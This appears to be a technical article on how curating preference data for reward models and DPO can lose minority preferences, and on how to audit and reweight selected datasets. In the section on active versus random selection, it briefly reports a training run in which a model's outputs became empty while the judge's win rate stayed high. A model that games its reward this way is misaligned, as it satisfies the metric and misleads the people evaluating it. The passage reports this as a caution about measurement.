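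The pipeline used these embeddings to find similar pairs, the opposite of selecting for diversity. When the current reward model misjudged a pair that people had checked, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs for language models to label. It retrieved fewer when the reward model was right, and fewest when the model was also confident. This could help keep a rare attribute in the data if the checked pairs included it and the reward model misjudged those pairs.

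The notes could also give some attributes more weight in the distance. For the older runner, a note about kidney risk would add several age-related words to a prompt whose only reference to age is the number 79. But the notes describe what a language model expects users to want, which may differ from an individual annotator's reason.

Later steps selected pairs by agreement. Fewer than 20 annotators checked the human-verified data, following a written guideline for each pair instead of their own taste. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on the verified judgments. In the large automatic stage, a pair could keep its original label if that label agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a group of language models.

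Such a filter can remove a minority preference however well the embedding represents it. An experimental version reversed the labels of discarded pairs to match the filter's judgments and added the pairs to the training data. This raised the average score of the largest Llama-based model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong by the benchmarks' standards. But any reversed pair that had recorded a genuine minority preference became training data for the opposite view. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that not all discarded pairs are incorrect or useless, and that their annotation protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences".

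They report that over 95% of the pairs are in English and about 2.5% in Chinese, and estimate that 73.8% have low controversy and 6.2% high. These figures describe the collection as a whole, so they don't show which attributes make up a smaller share of the 26 million pairs than of the 40 million.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) filters in the opposite direction. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps the minority's judgments that disagree with a global reward model and removes those that agree. So a judgment that one pipeline discards as noise can be the data another needs. This filter also introduces bias by making the minority look more different from everyone else than it is.

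### Active selection compared with chance

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested whether careful selection helps in online DPO, where the model generates new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. The active method first chose the prompts for which the model was least certain what to write. It then chose the pairs whose two responses differed most in the reward implied by the model. The baseline chose pairs at random, with the same budget for labels and training.

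The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three goals (harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions). The table shows some of the results for harmlessness, averaged over three runs. Win rates are against the model before DPO, and changes in accuracy are averages over seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
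|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.20 | −0.78 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |
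| Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |

With the two stronger judges, active selection never had a clear advantage in win rate and sometimes did much worse. Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection. The main benefit of active selection appeared when training was unstable, as with Gemma-2B and the safety reward model Beaver-7B. With that pair, the accuracy change under random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which suggests that at least one of the three runs collapsed.

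The study also documents a collapse with that model and judge, in which the model gradually stopped producing text. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Because the win rate can rise while the model produces less text, it is very weak evidence that training has preserved a minority's preferences.

Oh and colleagues tested one method based on uncertainty and rewards, and left diversity-based selection for future work. Their results are a good reason to include a random baseline in any comparison, but they don't settle whether choosing examples spread across the embedding space would beat random selection.

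### How training amplifies a majority

The loss of minority pairs can have a larger effect on a model than their share of the data suggests. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, examined what the best possible model under RLHF or DPO does when people disagree. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers one of two responses, that model generates the response with probability

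$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80–20 preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The optimal model multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, which is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the starting model favoured neither response, the optimal model would give the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

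For the user struggling with a loss, preserving the minority's 20% share of the judgments would therefore achieve almost nothing by itself, because the optimal model would still offer the spiritual response only about once in a million replies. Selection has more influence when opinion is nearly balanced. Suppose 52% of the judgments in a pool favour one response and selection lowers this to 48%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal model's probability of giving that response falls from 69% to 31%. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it falls from 99.97% to 0.03%.

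Selection also matters when a group's preference depends on something in the prompt. Suppose, as before, that annotators prefer a short answer about ibuprofen 90% of the time for the 24-year-old runner and 20% of the time for the 79-year-old. A model that learns this difference will almost always give the older runner the cautious answer. If selection removes the pairs about older runners, a model that treats both ages alike will give older runners the short answer with odds of 9¹⁰ to 1, even though 80% of annotators consider that answer worse for them.

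These figures describe an exact optimum, which real training may not reach, and assume that the starting model favours neither response. Slocum and colleagues also point out that amplifying the majority can be useful when disagreement is only noise. They note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's HH data, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error.

Soft Preference Learning instead splits the penalty into two parts, one for keeping outputs varied and one for staying close to the starting model. With a suitable setting, the optimal model gives each response in proportion to its share of the preferences, weighted by the starting model. But those are the preferences left after selection, so if deduplication had turned an 80–20 split into 100–0 or 50–50, the model would learn the altered split.

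### Collecting what the pool lacks

No selection rule can recover preferences that the pool never recorded. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed how often this happens because the candidate responses are too alike. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between responses written to express different values, including traditional versus secular values and security ("survival" values) versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which covered only 41% of people's preferences.

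Preference datasets usually collect candidate responses by sampling independently from one or more models. When four responses were sampled this way, only 15% of sets from the average model included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. An annotator with traditional values would usually have found no response that expressed them.

Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The prompt didn't name the values, so the models could evidently express them but seldom did by default.

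The study then tested whether models could learn preferences for each of the four values from PRISM's prompts. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses, including PRISM's originals from 21 models, beat their starting versions on the chosen value only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated responses from a single model won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and evaluated the results, so the experiment shows that the negatively correlated responses made the judge's standard easier to learn, but it is less direct evidence about how well the models would satisfy people.

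The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Subsets covering 2,215 annotators are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. A team could embed these explanations with the pairs, so that the embedded text would include some of the reasons for a preference.

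The dataset addresses gaps in the sampling frame, but only those its designers considered. Varied values in the responses don't guarantee prompts from older runners, and five countries are a small share of the world's total. Later selection can also discard much of what the dataset collected. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes the dataset unusually good for studying disagreement. If a team embedded only the prompts and deduplicated them, it would discard at least 90% of the judgments on these prompts, because it would keep at most one for each.

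### The missing direct experiment

No published study appears to have labelled a preference dataset by attribute, selected from it by embedding distance and reported how much of each attribute remained. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of data, such as the FairDeDup study of images and CuraWeb's figures for subjects in web text. DOG-DPO does select preference pairs, but it considers balance between source datasets rather than between groups of people or kinds of preference.

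A shortage of suitable data may be one reason. *BA-DPO* (2026), a study of annotators' biases, reports no known public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and has responses with markers of gender or race. But a team could already run a version of the experiment on Community Alignment, using country, language, age or the values that a preferred response expresses. The team could embed the data in each of the four ways, apply several selection rules, and compare the retention ratios with those of repeated random samples of the same size. This would require no model training.

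## Auditing a selected dataset with outside strata

Any team can run the missing experiment on its own data by auditing its selection with outside strata, which are groups defined by information that doesn't come from the encoder that guided the selection. The audit has six steps:

1. State the target population and the share each group should have.
2. List the attributes before looking at the selection.
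3. Label the whole pool from metadata, people's judgments or a language model.
4. Compute retention ratios and counts, including those for important combinations of attributes.
5. Compare them with repeated random selections of the same size.
6. Trace each loss to the step that caused it.

### The target and the list

A retention ratio can't reveal a fault in the pool. Equal quotas have a retention ratio of 0.71, but if the tail attribute makes up 5% of the target population, as supposed earlier, its selected share is only 0.30 of its target share. How to choose the target is still unsolved. In a conference talk, Eckman (2025) listed "What population do we weight to?" among the questions that need more research. A team can write down two candidates, such as its current users and everyone the model affects, and audit against both.

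The list of strata should cover prompts (language, dialect, a disclosed age), responses (whether one advises caution), judgments (whether the annotator sided with a minority) and annotators (country, religion). A text encoder receives only the prompts and responses. Writing the list and the labelling instructions first stops a team from settling on whichever version makes its selection look good. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-evaluation in which an adversary could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects just by choosing the labelling model and prompt.

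These habits come from survey research, and Eckman and colleagues argue that they would improve training data in general because surveys and labelling share two needs: answers should reflect each person's actual judgment, and the people who answer should represent the relevant population. They expect human feedback to be especially likely to fall short on both, because it consists of opinions, which depend more than factual answers on how the question is asked and who answers it. Much of the paper consists of hypotheses, but one experiment it describes directly supports the point about the first need. Researchers randomly assigned people to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language on either one screen or two. The two-screen version produced more labels of both kinds, and models trained on its data performed better.

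Machine learning researchers have been slow to adopt such methods, even when their data come from surveys. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a review of work published from 2000 to 2025, found that most studies applying machine learning to survey data did not account for the sampling design. It identified only 16 papers with relevant methodological contributions.

### Labelling the pool

Clusters from the encoder that made the selection are useless as strata for an audit. Under proportional quotas, every cluster has a retention ratio of about 1 by construction, no matter how many of its older runners the selection dropped. A classifier trained on the same embeddings is somewhat better, but its errors can correlate with the selection because both depend on where a pair lies in the embedding space.

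Metadata is the cheapest source, but it isn't always accurate. Eckman and colleagues note that some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. When people do the labelling, the order of examples can affect the results. Labellers in one study flagged fewer tweets as they went on, so the team should shuffle kept and rejected pairs together. It should also hide any label a model has suggested, because people tend to accept suggestions without correcting their errors.

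Language models can label millions of pairs, but their labels depend heavily on how the task is set up. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 reasonable task designs. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Repeating a run with the same model and design revealed little of this variation, with a median agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between designs was 0.76, and agreement with the human majority was 0.54. Showing a model six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share labelled as offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, which is more than the total share of many tail attributes. A team that labelled its pool in batches and its selected set one pair at a time could easily mistake this effect for a change in the data. It should label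 each pair once, in the pool, and keep that label if the pair is selected.

Labelling more pairs doesn't remove this kind of error. In Messing's analysis of 141 safety judgments, the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing's prompts all kept the same task and answer format, which may be why they mattered less than Reiter and colleagues' designs. A sensible precaution is to repeat the audit with a second model and a second format, and to distrust any retention ratio that changes much. Models can agree and still be wrong, so the team also needs a sample with labels it trusts to check them against.

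### Comparing the counts with chance

A random selection of 1,000 pairs from the example pool keeps 21 carriers on average. With $N$ pairs in the pool, $n$ selected and a pool share of $p$, the variance of that number is

$$n\,p(1-p)\,\frac{N-n}{N-1} = 18.5$$

so the standard deviation is 4.3. A selection with 15 carriers is 1.4 standard deviations below average, and about one random selection in ten does as badly. If the pool and the selection are both ten times as large, the comparison is between 150 carriers and 210, with a standard deviation of 13.6. The shortfall is now 4.4 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 selections. The retention ratio is 0.71 in both cases.

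Drawing random selections is safer than using the formula when the pool has more structure, such as several pairs per prompt. If the team selects whole prompts, several carriers can be selected together, so their number varies more than the formula predicts. The random selections should then also draw whole prompts. The team can compare the real selection with 999 random ones. If only four of these keep as few carriers as the real selection or fewer, the probability of a result this low by chance is about (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.5%.

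Even with a small pool, the team can get a clear result for a rule that has a random step by running it repeatedly. Ten runs of the equal quotas keep 15 carriers on average, with a standard error of about 1.1, so the average would be more than five standard errors below the 21 expected from random selection. A deterministic rule makes the same selection every time, so the team has only one result to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a retention ratio of 0.71 from that one selection at the 5% level, the team needs an attribute common enough for a random selection to keep roughly 80 carriers. If the team keeps a tenth of its pool, the pool must contain about 800 carriers.

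The audit should report the count, the retention ratio and the comparison with chance together, because a statistical test alone doesn't show how much a loss matters. The model will train on only 15 carriers whether or not chance explains the loss of the other 195. In a pool of many millions, a retention ratio of 0.99 can be statistically significant but have no practical importance.

Combinations of attributes are harder to audit. A selection can keep the right number of older people and the right number of dialect speakers but no older dialect speakers. If the pool has 20 of them, a random selection of one pair in ten misses them all 12% of the time, so a count of zero is weak evidence against the selection rule. Twenty attributes also form 190 two-way combinations, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about nine or ten false alarms even if nothing were wrong. It makes sense to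 check only the combinations for which the right answer plausibly differs, and to treat a zero as a reason to look at the rejected pairs.

### When the labels are wrong

When an attribute is rare, even small error rates can make many of the flags wrong. Suppose a language model flags 90% of carriers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of other pairs unflagged (its specificity). In the example pool, it flags 189 of the 210 carriers and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,790 other pairs, so about half of the flagged pairs are not carriers.

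These errors also make the loss look smaller. A selected set with 15 carriers would have about 33 flagged pairs in 1,000, or 3.3%, against 3.8% in the pool. The retention ratio would appear to be 0.86 instead of 0.71. In the pool ten times as large, the shortfall would shrink from 4.4 standard deviations to 2.9.

Writing $q$ for the flagged share, $p$ for the true share, and $\mathit{se}$ and $\mathit{sp}$ for sensitivity and specificity, the flagged share is

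$$q = \mathit{se}\,p + (1-\mathit{sp})(1-p)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q + \mathit{sp} - 1}{\mathit{se} + \mathit{sp} - 1}$$

For the pool, the corrected share is (0.0385 − 0.02)/0.88, or 2.1%. For the selected set, it is (0.0332 − 0.02)/0.88, or 1.5%. The correction therefore recovers both shares and their ratio of 0.71.

The correction requires a labeller that does better than chance and good estimates of both its error rates, which the team gets by checking its labels against trusted ones. Specificity is the harder one to estimate precisely enough. If the team estimates it from 500 pairs without the attribute, the 95% interval runs from about 96.8% to 99.2%, and the corrected share of the pool could be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.4%. Narrowing that range to 1.9% to 2.3% would take nearly 20,000 checked pairs, even if the team knew the sensitivity exactly.

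The error rates must also be the same in the selected set as in the pool, or the team must measure them separately. Diversity selection makes equal rates doubtful because it may favour unusual texts, which models may label less accurately. If specificity were 97% in the selected set and 98% in the pool, the uncorrected retention ratio would be 1.12, so a real loss would look like a gain.

Estimating a retention ratio takes less work. People can read the 385 or so flagged pairs in the pool, which include those in the selected set, and discard the false positives. About 189 carriers remain, of which 13 or 14 are in the selected set, and the ratio is again 0.71. Missed carriers don't affect the ratio as long as the model misses the same proportion in both sets. The readers should also see some unflagged pairs, with the model's labels hidden.

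### Finding the step that caused a loss

Most selections pass through several steps, and the retention ratios of the steps multiply to give the overall one. Suppose a different pipeline also reduced the example pool to 1,000 pairs with 15 carriers:

| After this step | Pairs | Carriers | Share | Retention ratio of the step | Standard deviations below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 10,000 | 210 | 2.1% | | |
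| Deduplication | 6,000 | 120 | 2.0% | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Quality filter | 3,000 | 45 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| Cluster quotas | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 1.00 | 0 |

The quality filter caused most of the loss, and a better encoder would not have prevented it. The filter's result was 2.8 standard deviations below chance, which is unlikely to be luck even allowing for three comparisons. The result for the whole pipeline was only 1.4 standard deviations below chance, because each further cut adds noise. To produce such a table, the pipeline must give each pair a permanent identifier and record which step removed it, as CuratorKIT does for rejected examples. Since a step's effect can depend on the steps before it, rerunning the pipeline without the suspected step is a useful check.

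Some steps remove an attribute without removing the pair. Puts and colleagues adapt a framework from survey research that separates errors in representation, like a gap in the sampling frame, from errors in measurement, such as data-processing mistakes. For example, a privacy filter that deletes ages would remove the age from the 79-year-old runner's question. The pair would stay in the dataset with its old label, so the retention ratio would still be perfect. The team should therefore also relabel a sample of the finished text.

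### Diversity scores and second encoders

A single diversity score is much easier to compute than any of this, but it can't take the place of the audit. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, sorted 21 such scores into four families:

- Distance-based measures summarise the distances between pairs of embeddings. The most popular is the mean pairwise distance.
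- Geometry-based measures describe the space the embeddings occupy, for instance by the volume of the smallest convex region that encloses them.
- Distribution-based measures describe how the embeddings spread over that space. The Vendi score, for example, estimates the effective number of distinct items.
- Graph-based measures connect the embeddings in a network and describe its structure.

All 21 take only vectors as input, so two datasets with the same vectors get the same score, whatever their attributes. Datasets with nearly the same vectors usually get nearly the same score. In the earlier example, the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) is 0.99 between the fern prompt and the younger runner's prompt, and 0.97 between the fern prompt and the older runner's. The score therefore slightly favours the pair without the older runner.

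The same change that reduces a rare attribute's share can also raise a diversity score. In the example pool, equal quotas move the split between the two regions from 80–20 to 50–50. The entropy of that split, a common diversity score, rises from 0.72 bits to its maximum of 1, while the attribute's expected share falls from 2.1% to 1.5%. In general, a rule that spreads examples over an embedding space will score well on measures of spread in that space.

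The scores can rank datasets wrongly even when the encoder registers the differences between them. Su and colleagues built sequences of datasets that varied in the number of categories, how evenly the data filled them, or how far apart they were, and checked whether each score put the datasets in the right order. Six scores did well on all three tests with simulated vectors, but none did with sentences from Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance was one of the weaker scores, and a graph-based score called Graph Entropy did best overall. With an encoder trained on style instead, the scores could no longer capture differences in subject. Su and colleagues advise users to check that an encoder is sensitive to the kind of diversity they want to measure. The Attribute Alignment Gap is one quick way to do so.

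A second encoder can reveal differences in diversity that the first one missed. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) present a tool in *emb-diversity* that computes 22 diversity measures with any encoder the user chooses. They applied it to about 800 essays written by people and by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the generated ones. With an encoder for style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the generated ones. The generated essays were much more alike in style, which the meaning encoder alone would not have shown.

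Another of their tests is closer to the problem of annotators. Each collection contained one recording of each of the same 327 sentences, divided among two to five speakers. With an encoder trained to recognise voices, the Vendi score rose from 12.6 for two speakers to 26.5 for five. An encoder given only the transcripts would have produced the same score for every collection, because the words were identical. Likewise, a text encoder can't detect who judged a preference pair if the text doesn't include that information.

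A second encoder is more useful for defining strata than for producing another score, because strata show which group shrank. The team can cluster the pool with a style encoder and compute a retention ratio for each cluster. The clusters are valid outside strata if the selection never used that encoder.

### A partial audit of preference data

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes a check of this kind in its selection of UltraMix, a smaller dataset drawn from five public preference datasets. The team used Llama-3.3-70B to sort the prompts into 12 task categories and a reward model to score the responses. They kept pairs with good prompts, high-scoring preferred responses and labels that agreed with the reward model, and removed duplicate prompts. Their check flags any category whose retention ratio, its share of the selection divided by its share of the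 five datasets together, is less than $1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is a tolerance the team chooses.

The paper's tables give the shares for each dataset. Weighting them by the datasets' approximate sizes gives the shares of the combined pool and the retention ratios for some of the categories:

| Task | Share of the pool | Share of UltraMix | Retention ratio, first version | Retention ratio, final version |
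|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 35.2% | 32.7% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Reasoning | 7.5% | 7.4% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Mathematics | 13.7% | 19.0% | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Role playing | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Other | 1.2% | 0.1% | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed breakdown. They conflict with a table in the main text, which, for example, lists information seeking as 48.6% of the largest dataset instead of 38.3%.

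With a tolerance of 10%, the check would flag every category here except mathematics. But Djuhera and colleagues added pairs only to the categories they associate with following instructions, mainly information seeking and reasoning. "Other" shrank from roughly 5,400 pairs to about 200. Some of the removed pairs may have been worthless, but unusual requests are also likely to end up in a category for whatever fits nowhere else.

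The final version averaged higher scores than the largest of the five datasets, 56.0 against 54.0 with one model and 62.1 against 59.6 with another. These averages cover 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and similar skills, so they would hardly show a loss in brainstorming or role playing.

The audit also leaves out language. Djuhera and colleagues labelled the language of each prompt but did not use it in their recipe, because earlier work had found no significant link between language and performance after training. About 12% of the largest dataset was in languages other than English, mostly French and German. The labels for all five datasets and for UltraMix are public, so anyone could compute the retention ratio for each language. The selection also used quality scores rather than distances between embeddings, so the table doesn't show how diversity selection treats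 rare tasks.

### Whether a good audit predicts a good model

A dataset can pass an audit and still train a poor model. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compares audit results with classifier performance for news and sentiment classification in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each of the eight combinations of task and language, a language model generated candidate examples, and five selection methods each kept 64. Another language model judged whether the labels were correct, and other checks covered leaked test data, superficial cues and inconsistent labels. The researchers then trained a classifier on each selection plus the same 64 real examples and measured its macro-F1, which averages a score of 0 to 1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

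| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Examples failing a check | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 76.7% | 48.6% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality (AlpaGasus) | 89.0% | 24.6% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity (DEITA) | 86.9% | 29.9% | 0.128 |
| Random among those passing the checks (CoSDA-EQ) | 83.6% | 10.9% | 0.133 |
| Ranked by all the checks (CoSDA-V2) | 90.4% | 16.2% | 0.163 |

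The selection with the most correct labels did no better than taking the first 64 examples. Within the eight combinations, the rank correlation between correct labels and Macro-F1 averaged 0.04.

That number is weak evidence that audits carry no information about performance. When there is no relationship, a rank correlation over five methods has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average of eight is uncertain by about 0.35 in either direction. The study also used only one random seed, and in three of the eight combinations most of the classifiers had collapsed to the same score. Without those three, the correlation was 0.50. The results do show that the cleanest selection need not train the best classifier. Ha Xuan and colleagues present the work as a case study and recommend reporting audit results and model performance for the same selected sets.

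Their audit measured the quality of examples, and a retention ratio measures who and what the examples represent, but neither measures how the trained model behaves. In FairDeDup's experiments, small changes in a group's share had no simple relationship to changes in the model's treatment of that group. A team that wants to know whether its model serves older people has to test the model on older people's questions. The audit is still worth doing first, because it costs less than training and can explain a bad result. It is more conclusive when it finds a loss than when it doesn't. If no carriers remain, the model can't have learned anything from them in this stage of training, but if 21 remain, they may or may not be enough.

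### Attributes nobody listed

The audit can measure retention only for attributes on the list, so it leaves out any that nobody thought to include. Similarly, Eckman and colleagues point out that many studies don't record labellers' characteristics, which makes it impossible to detect how those characteristics affected the labels. Later statistical adjustment can't correct for characteristics that weren't recorded.

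Reading rejected pairs is the simplest way to extend the list. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of an attribute found in 1% of the rejected pairs. For an attribute found in 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The reader must still notice the example, and someone who doesn't know a dialect may see only bad spelling.

The team can also train a classifier to tell kept pairs from rejected ones using words, style and metadata instead of the selecting encoder's embeddings. If it does much better than chance, the features it relies on are candidates for the list. Clusters from a second encoder can also suggest candidates, as can a sharp drop in a category like "Other". All three methods can point to a loss before anyone has named the missing attribute, but they can't detect one that leaves no trace in the data being examined, such as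 an unrecorded reason for a preference.

A team is most likely to protect the attributes on its audit list, so audit results can improve every year while unlisted attributes are preserved no better than before. On average, random selection preserves the share of every attribute, listed or not, which is a strong reason to select some of the data at random.

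## Correcting the sample by allocation and weighting

Even random selection can leave too few examples of a rare attribute to learn from. For attributes it has listed and labelled, a team can decide how many pairs to take from each group before selecting any. If it has already selected pairs at random with known probabilities, it can weight them so that the sample represents the pool. Both corrections work with any encoder, unlike FairDeDup's prototypes or a retrained distance.

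### Setting the numbers before selection

Suppose a team treats the 210 carriers in the example pool as one stratum and the other 9,790 pairs as another. With proportional allocation, a sample of 1,000 pairs then contains exactly 21 carriers, whereas a simple random sample contains 21 only on average.

A team can go further by setting a minimum count, or floor, for carriers. Suppose it requires 60 carriers and draws the other 940 pairs from the rest of the pool, choosing at random within each stratum. Each carrier then has an inclusion probability of 60/210 and a design weight of 3.5. Every other pair has a probability of 940/9,790 and a weight of about 10.4. Carriers make up 6% of the selected set, but after weighting they count as 60 × 3.5 = 210 pairs out of 10,000, which matches their 2.1% share of the pool.

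The right floor depends on what the team needs to know about carriers. If 80% of the carriers' pairs favour a cautious answer, a random sample of 21 carriers gives an estimate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 60 reduces it to about 4.

Neyman's 1934 paper on representative sampling also contains a rule for dividing a sample between strata, now called Neyman allocation:

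$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of places for stratum $h$, $N_h$ is its size and $S_h$ is the standard deviation, within the stratum, of whatever the team wants to estimate. Larger and more variable strata get more places. If a model's loss varies equally among carriers and other pairs, the rule gives proportional allocation. If the standard deviation is 1.5 among carriers and 0.5 among the rest, carriers get 1,000 × 315/(315 + 4,895), or about 60 places. The team can estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot sample. But the rule minimises the error of an overall average, so it gives few places to a small stratum with ordinary variability. If the team cares a great deal about such a stratum, the stratum needs a guaranteed minimum number of places.

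The labels that define the strata can contain errors. The language-model labeller in the earlier example flagged 385 pairs, of which 189 were carriers. Drawing 118 flagged pairs and 882 unflagged ones gives about 60 carriers on average, two of them from the unflagged pairs. About half of the 118 flagged places go to pairs that aren't carriers. Labelling errors don't bias the weighted result, because the weights, 385/118 for flagged pairs and 9,615/882 for unflagged ones, depend only on how the team drew the pairs.

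In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used allocation to build training data for 15 preference dimensions, such as creativity, candour and care with numbers. They collected prompts from ten public datasets and asked a language model which dimensions each prompt could test. Random sampling lets common kinds of request dominate, so when they selected 20,000 prompts, they tried to equalise the number that tested each dimension. One prompt can test several dimensions, so the groups of prompts for each dimension overlap, unlike ordinary strata.

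Their small model's average over 16 benchmarks rose from 32.8 to 44.8. But the paper is mainly about a schedule for introducing the dimensions during training, and standard reinforcement learning on the same 20,000 prompts reached 39.3. Both runs used the balanced prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the balancing helped. The dimensions are also qualities of answers, so equal counts don't ensure that the sample keeps data from older users or dialect speakers.

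### Weights for a finished selection

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, uses design weights to estimate a total for the whole pool:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the selected set, $y_i$ is the quantity of interest for pair $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability. Pair $i$ enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and then contributes $y_i/\pi_i$, so its average contribution is $y_i$. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any quantity, as long as every pair has a positive inclusion probability.

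Sampling 500 pairs from each region of the example pool gives each sampled pair a weight of 16 in the dense region and 4 in the sparse one. The sample has an expected 12.5 carriers from the dense region and 2.5 from the sparse one, for a weighted total of 12.5 × 16 + 2.5 × 4 = 210. Weighting therefore restores the pool's 2.1% carrier rate in expectation, although the expected rate in the unweighted sample is only 1.5%.

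The same weights can go into the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i \log \sigma(m_i)}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

The margin $m_i$ is the argument of $\sigma$ in the Bradley–Terry formula for a reward model, or in the DPO loss. After weighting, a dense pair in the equal-quota sample counts four times as much as a sparse pair.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* divides each pair's weight by the sum of the weights in its training batch to keep update sizes steady. The weights then have less effect when batches are small. With one pair per batch, the weight cancels. With two, the dense region gets 65% of the influence on average instead of the intended 80%, and with 32 it gets about 79%. Dividing by a constant instead avoids the problem.

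Unequal weights also make estimates less precise. Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{500 \times 16^2 + 500 \times 4^2} \approx 735$$

Weighting therefore reduces the equal-quota sample's effective size by about a quarter. The formula applies when the weights are unrelated to what the team is measuring. Most carriers have a weight of 16, so the loss is larger for this attribute. A simple random sample of about 650 pairs would estimate its share equally well. With the floor of 60 carriers, the effective size is 974, because 940 of the pairs have the same weight.

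Post-stratification adjusts the weights to match counts the team already knows. Suppose the equal quotas draw 11 dense carriers and 4 sparse ones, whose weights add up to 192, but the pool contains 210 carriers. The team can multiply the carriers' weights by 210/192 and slightly reduce the other weights, so that the weighted counts match the pool.

If the team knows the total for each attribute but not for combinations of them, it can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one total at a time and repeats until they all match. For example, suppose a sample of 1,000 has 30 older people and 50 dialect speakers, including 5 people who are both, and the pool's shares imply 50 and 100. Raking first multiplies the older people's weights by 50/30, then multiplies the dialect speakers' weights by whatever brings their new total to 100. After a few rounds the weights settle, and each older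 dialect speaker counts about 2.9 times. Raking preserves the sample's association between age and dialect, so if selection distorted that association, the error remains. The training set also still has only five older dialect speakers.

### Pairs that no weight can recover

Deterministic rules, such as a quality ranking or a fixed threshold, give every rejected pair an inclusion probability of zero. *DataFlex* (2026), which describes a framework for changing a model's data during training, cites work that treats selection as a special case of reweighting in which each weight is 0 or 1. Rejecting a pair then sets its weight to 0, and multiplying that weight later leaves it at 0.

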